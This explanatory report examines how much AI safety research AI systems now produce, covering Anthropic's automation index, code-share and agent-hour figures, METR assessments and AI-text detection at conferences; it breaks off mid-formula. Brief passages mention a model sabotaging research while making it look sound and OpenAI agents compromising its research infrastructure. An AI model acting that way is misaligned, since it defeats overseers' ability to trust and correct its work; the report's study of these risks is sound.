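# Tracking how much of AI safety research is produced by AI systems

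## What does it mean for an AI system to have produced safety research?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend and to find out whether they do. It includes alignment, which Fortune (2026) describes as getting AI models to follow human intentions and values. It also includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Researchers in companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes do this work, and since about 2025 they have given AI systems a growing share of it.

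The findings matter because AI companies act on them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model undergoes alignment tests when company staff start using it, before outsiders do. Evaluations also affect the terms of release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at the "Critical" level of the company's risk framework, which requires stronger safeguards.

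Even a preliminary finding can slow work on a model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), early evidence of the same ability led the company to confine Astra to more secure research environments on August 7. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, though most of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI has also said that empirical safety research could inform a decision on whether the field should slow down. An error in such research could lead a company to release a dangerous model or withhold a harmless one.

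### The steps of a project

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps such as coding, running experiments and writing, with limited human direction. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

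An AI system's contribution to a research project depends on which tasks make up the project. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, proposed a list of tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O\*NET's own tasks are much too broad for this purpose. One of those for computer scientists, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI divides research at a frontier AI company into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and then into more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each task from 0 to 5. OpenAI has since used the six phases to sort the output of its researchers' coding agents. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and the ratings quite subjective. It also warns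 that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

The list covers AI research and development (R&D) as a whole. So does the definition in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which includes both safety research and research to make models more capable. Most evidence about research agents comes from this mix of research. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do.

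Deciding what to work on comes first and continues throughout a project, since someone has to keep choosing which lines of work to continue. People still make most of these decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output, and its staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Volume of output is a poor measure of decision-making, however, because it takes only one sentence to abandon a project. Agents can also give useful advice on the next step. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's proposal 51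 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20 percent of the time. The 64 percent therefore measures how often a model could improve on a choice already known to be weak, not whether it has better judgement overall.

Design means turning a question into hypotheses and a plan for testing them. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that does this kind of work on an alignment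 problem, usually with a measurable target.

Agents contribute most in the build phase, which covers code and datasets. They write and edit whole files, run them and fix what breaks. Many of Anthropic's staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human code at the company. Agents can also generate data. For example, an evaluation of deception needs hundreds of situations in which a model might lie, and an agent can write them.

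Running an experiment may mean only starting a program. But a large training run needs someone to monitor it, catch problems and fix them. At OpenAI, researchers' use of agents for this work rose notably between January and August 2026. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, whereas a person would have needed an estimated two to three days.

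Agents analyze results by drawing charts and looking for patterns across runs, and they can also rerun published work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, success rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a number is easier than interpreting it, and people still often step in on longer tasks of all kinds. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

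The last of Epoch AI's phases is communication, which includes papers, reports and status updates. Agents draft all of these. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by users in many occupations. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10 percent of sessions in October 2025 to about 20 percent in April 2026.

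Review should count as a seventh step, because a safety finding is credible only after someone other than its producer has tried to find fault with it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, given its sample size and how it framed its questions. AI agents also do reviews, so far mostly of code. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase, and the company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because agents write so much of the code.

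### One project, several shares

A contribution is one identifiable piece of a research project, such as an idea, a code change, an analysis, a paragraph or a review. The share of contributions that came from AI depends on which contributions one counts.

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether a new model deceives its users. It builds an evaluation of 1,000 simulated conversations in which the model has made a mistake and would score better by hiding it. A research agent writes most of the code, runs every experiment and drafts half the report. People make four of the five decisions that determine the conclusion: they choose the scenarios, define deception, pick the version of the model to test, and set the pass mark at deception in fewer than 2 percent of conversations. The agent makes the fifth when it discards 60 conversations as malformed.

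| Unit | AI's part | AI share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,800 of 4,000 | 95% | How much of the code did no person write? |
| Words of the report | 3,000 of 6,000 | 50% | How much of the wording came from a model? |
| Experiments | all | 100% | Who was in a position to notice something odd during a run? |
| Decisions | 1 of 5 | 20% | Who settled what the study concluded? |

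The 95 percent figure is the right one for someone worried about bugs. It is nearly irrelevant to someone about to rely on the conclusion, and the 20 percent figure is much closer to what that person needs.

The 20 percent figure is also flawed, because it treats all decisions as equal. Suppose the model deceived the user in 15 of the 940 remaining conversations, a rate of 1.6 percent, and passed. If the 60 discarded conversations contained another 12 cases, the rate over all 1,000 would have been 2.7 percent, and the model would have failed. The agent's single decision to discard those 60 therefore determined the result. But the people who set the pass mark also determined it, since the model would have passed either way with a mark of 3 percent. Responsibility for a conclusion can't be divided into shares that add up to 100 percent. And if the agent had only proposed the exclusion, and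 a researcher had approved it in a batch of thirty routine changes without opening the conversations, it is unclear whose decision it was.

Anthropic tried to measure shares of decisions in real work by studying Claude Code sessions. A classifier (itself an AI model) listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and about 20 percent of the execution decisions. These were general coding sessions, so the percentages are weak evidence about safety research in particular. The distinction is also imperfect for research, because a decision that looks like execution can change the answer, as discarding malformed data did in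 the invented project.

Counting lines of code is not much easier. Anthropic has said that Claude writes more than 80 percent of its code, and also that it writes 90 percent or more. The lower figure covers only lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude, while the higher one, a public estimate by its leadership, includes scripts and experimental code. People did not write all of the remaining code, because some of it is auto-generated and the tracing has gaps. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output does not mean a proportional rise in research, because coding is only part of the job. Anthropic published a broader measure, of how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported the headline result in *Anthropic says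 Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That 26 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted as work and what it counted as leading.

### How anyone would know

A contribution's provenance covers which person or model made it, how, from what, and who checked it. The easiest way to learn about it is disclosure, a statement by an author or reviewer that AI was involved. Kwa opens with a note that Claude checked the mathematics and no second human did. No reader could have worked that out from the rest of the text. Disclosure relies on authors to remember what the AI did, to think it worth mentioning and to be honest about it.

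Detection software estimates from the wording alone whether an AI system wrote a text, so it needs no cooperation from authors. In the invented deception study, even a perfect detector would recover only the 50 percent, because a report's wording doesn't show who wrote the code or who threw out 60 conversations.

The remaining option is to record provenance during the work, by storing an account of where each contribution came from. Such records are easier to keep for AI agents than for people because, as Chan and colleagues observe, AI systems leave extensive logs and can feasibly be monitored continuously. They propose that companies tag AI-generated outputs and later check how many turned out to be defective under different levels of human oversight. Provenance records can be incomplete, as the gaps in Anthropic's code tracing show. But of these methods, only a provenance record could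 lead a reviewer to the 60 missing conversations if the team had never noticed them.

It matters whether AI systems produced a piece of research because their work can go wrong in ways that the finished paper does not reveal. Different models may make the same mistakes on the same items, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. A model might also sabotage a project by steering it to a wrong or useless result while making the work look sound. People who hand research over to AI systems may lose the understanding they need to check it, a worry that some Anthropic staff have raised about supervising Claude.

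## How much of the research inside AI companies is done by AI systems?

Anthropic has made the most direct attempt to answer this question. Its R&D Automation Index, introduced on September 17, 2026, rates how far Claude carries out the company's AI research and development. Unlike most other measures, it covers planning and analysis as well as code. On this index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic gave no separate figure for its safety teams, so outsiders can't use the index to work out how much safety research Claude does.

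### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

Anthropic took a sample of its staff and collected about 15,000 tasks they worked on in July 2026 from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It then sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, from broad areas to narrow kinds of task. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, reported that 378 of the nodes are at the narrowest level. Each of these covers about 40 tasks on average, so the index rates kinds of work rather than individual tasks.

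One Claude model then investigated how staff do each kind of work and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model assigned an automation level from AL0 to AL5, following the scale Epoch AI had proposed in June.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
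| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
| AL5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The judge put more than 90 percent of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. It put 26 percent at AL4, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. Even at AL4, where the AI "leads", a person still makes the request, corrects the agent and approves what it produces. In the invented deception study, writing the evaluation code would probably be AL4 work, even though people chose the scenarios and set the pass mark.

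As a check, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Claude and a staff member chose the same level 59 percent of the time, while two staff members did so only 35 percent of the time. Claude and staff were within one level of each other in 97 percent of cases. Claude can agree with staff more often than they agree with each other if their ratings scatter around a typical answer and Claude's are usually close to it.

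These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often raters would match by chance. If two raters each randomly assigned 26 percent of the work to AL4, 65 percent to AL3 and 9 percent to AL2, they would choose the same level about half the time and come within one level about 95 percent of the time. The rates of 59 and 97 percent are not much higher. The staff's low agreement suggests that they spread their ratings more widely than this, in which case chance matches would be rarer and the 59 percent would be further above chance.

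Being within one level is also not very reassuring, because the headline figure of 26 percent depends on the boundary between AL3 and AL4. It would rise to about 32 percent if a tenth of the AL3 work belonged at AL4, and fall to about 17 percent if a third of the AL4 work belonged at AL3. The rise since February has the same weakness, because work that moved just across the boundary counts in full, even if little changed in practice.

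Another problem is that Claude was rating its own contribution. Work records preserve an agent's actions in detail but much less of what a person was thinking, so a model that relies on them could easily overrate the agent's contribution. A second Claude model may make the same mistake, since its training was similar. The rating could also be too low if staff use agents in places that leave few records. Ratings from another company's model would help, as would reconstructions of individual tasks by people who know the work but didn't take part in it.

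Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer result. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still reported the September result as current a month later.

### From lines of code to research

The share of code written by AI is the better-known figure. Before Claude Code's research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 that share had passed 80 percent, and daily output per engineer was eight times its 2024 level.

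If output per engineer is eight times its old level and up to 20 percent of it isn't traceable to Claude, that remainder could be as much as 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge. Much of it is probably auto-generated or untraced code rather than extra code written by engineers, but the arithmetic illustrates why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of who does the research. A company would reach 80 percent if agents took over four fifths of its programmers' work, but also if its programmers carried on as before and agents added four lines for every human one.

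Some of the added work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the estimate doesn't show that Claude saved the company four years of labour.

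Kwa tried to work out how much more research a person gets done when code output rises eightfold. His starting point is a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which research depends on code and on everything else a researcher produces. If AI helps only with code, the increase in research output is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. So an eightfold increase in code implies a bit less than a threefold increase in research per person, provided that each line is worth as much as it used to be.

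Kwa's estimate of U barely changed in a more general model that varies how easily code can substitute for other work, such as thinking about what to test. If substitution is difficult, faster coding soon stops being useful and researchers move their time to other work. For code output to have risen eightfold, coding must then have become about 23 times faster, which frees a lot of time for other work, and U is 2.75. If substitution is easy, researchers spend most of their day on code, which needs to be only about five times faster, and U is 2.9. The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), the value at which a small change in substitutability has no effect on the estimate. The eightfold rise does rule out one extreme, because if other work were a strict bottleneck and took half of researchers' time before AI, code output could at most have doubled.

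The assumption that new lines are as valuable as old ones is more doubtful. Kwa gets a range of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Code written with AI may also be longer. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the middle of that range, 1.83, lowers the estimate to about 2. People also build things they don't need because building has become easy and fun. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check. However, his model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code, which would raise the estimate. He settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree.

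Research as a whole speeds up by less than this, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It estimates the overall speed-up by raising the factor by which labour grows to the power 0.55, raising the factor by which compute grows to the power 0.45, and multiplying the two. With compute held fixed, 2.8 times as much research labour gives a speed-up of about 1.8. Doubling the overall pace would require each researcher to become about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are rough, but they explain how a company can produce eight times as much code while its research progresses less than twice as fast.

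### Agent hours and success rates

OpenAI's best-known figure measures time rather than code. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once.

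Runtime measures how long an agent was busy, regardless of what it produced, so the 3.1 figure doesn't show that AI does 76 percent (3.1 out of 4.1) of OpenAI's research. An agent that spends three hours on a dead end adds as much runtime as one that spends three hours finding a serious bug. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast at the same tasks, the 3.1 figure would halve.

Spending figures have a similar problem, but they show how unevenly people use agents. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI computation per day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

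Some signs suggest that agents are replacing help from colleagues, which neither the runtime nor the spending figures could establish. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that made up for the decline. The number of experiments per researcher running them also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too.

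OpenAI also measured whether its agents succeed. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, measured by the time a person would have needed. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That exclusion is reasonable, but it removes a lot of what makes research difficult, because it is often harder to tell whether an experiment has answered its question than whether a program runs.

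Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's results because the two companies define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if a Claude model judges that Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. OpenAI counts tasks as successful even when a person stepped in, as people often did on the longer ones, so some of its successes would be failures under Anthropic's rule.

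### What staff believe, and what a trial can measure

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

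There's good reason to doubt such estimates. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Some of that gap came from inexperience with the tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic. AI systems have also improved enormously since then, but the trial still shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

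Anthropic relied more heavily on a smaller survey, which METR criticised, in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. The model already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so they were no longer informative. The argument rested mainly on the survey, which covered 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also objected that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace a researcher.

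A randomised trial comparing work with and without AI would be better evidence, but METR could not run one because developers are now so reluctant to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud instead gave every participant an AI model and randomised which one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

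That is the gain from one model to its successor, so the gain over working with no AI could be much larger. But it comes from a pilot with one task, which suits AI unusually well because the score is how fast the code runs. Few tasks in safety research can be scored so easily. On a similar test at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made training code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

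### Are the companies actually moving faster?

If AI does a lot of the research, models should be improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence of this. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

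The public part uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

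METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for four fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. This matches the figure from Kwa's model and Greenblatt's rule of thumb, but both calculations are so uncertain that the match may well be luck.

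Anthropic uses a doubling of its research pace as a threshold in assessing risk. In April 2026 the company said AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the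 company's early-warning threshold.

The speed of a company's research doesn't show what share of the work AI does. A company could double its pace with AI doing a minority of the work, if that minority had been the bottleneck. It could also hand most of its work to AI and speed up only slightly, if everyone then had to wait for computing power. A faster pace also becomes visible only after the models exist. In a July note on a new way of scoring agents, METR (2026) called this measure "intrinsically a lagging metric" and pointed out that attributing progress to AI requires separate estimates of what people and compute contributed.

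### The numbers companies could publish

In March 2026, well before most of these figures came out, Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. The metrics cover how much of the work AI does and the effects of that automation, such as whether it speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. They complained that most existing data came from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens inside a company.

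One proposed metric is the capital share of research spending, meaning the part of the budget that goes to things like computing power instead of staff. If AI replaces researchers, money should move from salaries to compute. But the same shift occurs when a company trains bigger models, so a rising share doesn't necessarily mean that AI is replacing researchers. OpenAI's spending per researcher is part of the data needed, but nobody can calculate the share without also knowing salaries and the rest of the compute budget.

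Another is how researchers divide their time, which would be especially useful next to the code figures. In Kwa's model, if researchers spent less time coding, that would mean other work had become the bottleneck, whereas if they spent more, it would mean code was substituting for that other work. Neither Anthropic's account of its code output nor OpenAI's account of its agents includes such a breakdown.

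Chan and colleagues also want companies to track incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. Companies have disclosed some of these. For example, OpenAI has said that in July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it temporarily shut down the service used for training. But reports of individual serious incidents don't provide a rate, which one would need to see whether the problem was growing.

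The proposal to tag AI-generated outputs and count later defects also remains largely unfulfilled. Anthropic's related estimate of how many past bugs its automated reviewer would have caught measures how well AI checks code. It doesn't compare defects in work that people reviewed closely with defects in work they barely looked at.

Companies have published parts of what GovAI asked for: Anthropic's index, staff estimates, some figures on compute and monitoring, and OpenAI's agent data. They choose what to release and when, and they define terms such as "success" differently. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". That still seems right, although there is now considerably more evidence.

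### The missing figure for safety research

Anthropic reports that about 6 percent of its compute went to safety research in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, and that safety made up about 12 percent of the work that AI drove. It cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6 percent doesn't measure how much effort the company puts into safety.

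The two numbers also don't measure how much of the safety research AI does. If agents do 100 units of work and 12 of these are for safety, then safety is 12 percent of their work, however much safety work people do. But AI's share of safety research is 80 percent if people do 3 units of safety work, 50 percent if they do 12, and 20 percent if they do 48.

No AI company publishes the share of its safety research that AI systems do. The 26 percent from Anthropic's index is a poor substitute, because safety research could be more or less automated than other research. Evaluations need a lot of code and test data but often little compute, which suits agents. But much of the difficulty is in judging matters such as what should count as deception, or whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Agents are weakest at that kind of judgement, and the evidence on their progress comes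 mostly from tasks with clear answers.

Anthropic may already have most of what it needs to produce the figure. It has rated hundreds of kinds of work, and it could mark which of them serve safety and report their levels separately. Some would be hard to classify. A repair to the training cluster helps both safety and capabilities teams, and the same deception test might support a risk report and guide the training of a commercial model. Anthropic would have to choose a rule for shared work and publish it with the result, because the choice could change the figure substantially.

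## How much published safety research is written by AI systems?

Anyone can estimate how much of a published paper's wording came from an AI system, without relying on what AI companies choose to disclose about their research. Nobody appears to have done this for safety research as a whole. The closest available analysis covers an interpretability workshop, where AI-written papers and reviews became much more common between 2024 and 2026. Counts at larger venues also rose steeply, but they depend heavily on what the analysts treated as AI-written.

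### The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop

In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno justified a third edition of their workshop partly on safety grounds, because people still understand neural networks poorly. The workshop, held at large machine-learning conferences, received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026.

The field was growing anyway, and the organisers didn't try to separate that growth from the effect of AI tools. But AI tools could help explain some of the increase. Papers with a single author rose from 9 percent of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24 percent in 2026 (about 190), which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one paper in the same edition rose from 6 to 19 percent, and one person was first author on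 six.

The organisers, who are experts in the field, read hundreds of abstracts and often couldn't work out what one claimed after three readings. They then ran every submission and review from all three editions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into chunks of a few hundred words and gives each chunk a probability of containing AI-generated text. The organisers flagged chunks that scored above 0.75 and defined a paper's AI score as the percentage of its chunks that were flagged. Even a score of 100 percent doesn't mean that AI wrote every word, because a flagged chunk can include human sentences.

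Papers heavily flagged as AI-written became more common over the three editions, but they did badly in review. More than 90 percent of spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had an AI score below 25 percent. AI scores rose steadily from the top tier to the bottom and were highest among rejected papers. Single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors also had higher AI scores than average.

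Screening accounts for part of this pattern. Before review, the organisers used Pangram to flag suspicious abstracts and a second program to look for invented references. One of the organisers then read each flagged paper, and they rejected 59 of the 801 submissions at this stage, so high AI scores among those 59 are unsurprising. The gradient among papers that went to reviewers is better evidence that AI-written papers were worse on average, though reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like AI. It doesn't show that using AI made any given paper worse, since people with little to report may be the most likely to have a model write their paper. Accepted papers contained less AI text than submissions overall, so counts of submissions overstate the AI share of published work.

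Reviewers used AI as well. Almost every review read as human-written in 2024. By 2026, half of the reviews had at least one flagged chunk, and 17 percent had every chunk flagged. These figures are coarser than those for papers because most reviews are only a few chunks long.

AI-written reviews also rated AI-written papers higher than human-written reviews did. The mean recommendation for heavily flagged papers was 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones. The two groups of reviews covered different papers, so the organisers also looked at 24 heavily flagged papers that had received at least one review of each kind. They counted a review only if the detector was confident about every chunk. On these papers, recommendations in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average, and all four component ratings were more favourable.

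Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI-written reviews went to better papers. But reviewers who let AI write their reviews may be more lenient, or may have read the paper less closely. The sample is also small, and because all 24 papers were heavily flagged, the comparison can't show whether AI-written reviews are more generous to AI-written text or to every paper. If the gap is real, though, more AI reviewing would weaken the filter that has kept most AI-written papers out of the top tiers.

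### Counts at larger venues

NeurIPS also has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new experiments. Its 2026 rules allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing but not for writing the paper. The track's chairs used the same version of Pangram and the same threshold as the workshop to check compliance. NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2 percent, had an AI score of 100 percent, and the track rejected 178 submissions without review. The chairs also ran the test on papers from other venues for comparison.

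| Papers | AI score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS evaluations and datasets, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

None of the 2022 papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, had an AI score of even 50 percent. Those papers came out before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the NeurIPS figures. FAccT's low figure for 2025 is less informative because it covers accepted papers, while the NeurIPS figures cover submissions. The evaluations and datasets track is probably the closest of these to safety research, much of which consists of building tests for models.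 The share of the track's papers with an AI score of at least 50 percent rose from 5.6 to 43.7 percent in one year.

When the NeurIPS chairs cut the chunks from about 300 words to about 100, the share of position papers scoring 90 percent or more fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. One reason is that a long chunk can be flagged for the AI sentences in it even if a person wrote the rest. But Pangram also misses more AI text in shorter chunks. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten papers in full, and only seven of them scored 90 percent or more with the shorter chunks. If that detection rate held for the real submissions, 12.7 percent would correspond to about 18 percent. Ten papers are too few for more than a rough estimate, but the plausible figures for the same set of submissions still differ by a factor of two or three.

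Pangram, the company that makes the detector, did its own analysis of ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. It found that 9 percent of submissions were more than half AI-generated and that 21 percent of reviews were fully AI-generated. Pangram benefits if people think its product is needed, but its figure for reviews is close to the workshop's 17 percent.

Many researchers also post papers on arXiv, a public server that does not require peer review. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran Pangram on the titles and abstracts of a sample of computer science papers there. From 2023 to 2025, the flagged share rose from 2.7 to 23.3 percent among papers reporting original research, and from 7.4 to 43.3 percent among surveys and position papers. Abstracts overstate the use of AI because some authors have a model write the abstract and little else. When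 Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58 percent of them. By full text, the 2025 figures were 16 percent for original research and 26 percent for surveys and position papers.

Elazar and Antoniak also sorted papers by topic, using labels from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. The AI rate for the topic "Safety Research" was 15.9 percent. This is a poor estimate for AI safety because OpenAlex's label doesn't match the field, and about 60 percent of the papers under it were surveys or position papers. The sample also goes back to 2020, and the years before ChatGPT lower the average. A more reasonable guess is that safety papers resemble other computer science papers. In that case, roughly a sixth of safety papers posted in 2025 were largely AI-written, and the NeurIPS figures suggest that the share has risen a lot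 since.

Safety researchers publish many results as posts on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count for either. Running a detector over LessWrong's posts would give a misleadingly low number, because the site automatically rejects posts that score above a detector threshold, according to the announcement *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Most of the posts that a detector would catch therefore never appear. AI help can also go undetected. In comments on the announcement, one user wrote that AI had helped substantially with four of their widely read posts, including some on interpretability. A moderator replied that the site's detector would not have flagged any of them.

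### Labelling texts and estimating proportions

Pangram is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI text, and it labels each new text separately. The workshop organisers needed such labels to compare two reviews of the same paper. But estimating how much AI text a large collection contains doesn't require deciding which texts are AI-written.

Weixin Liang and co-authors developed a method for this in 2024, and Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, gives a full account of it. The method treats a collection as a mixture of human and AI sentences:

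observed text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

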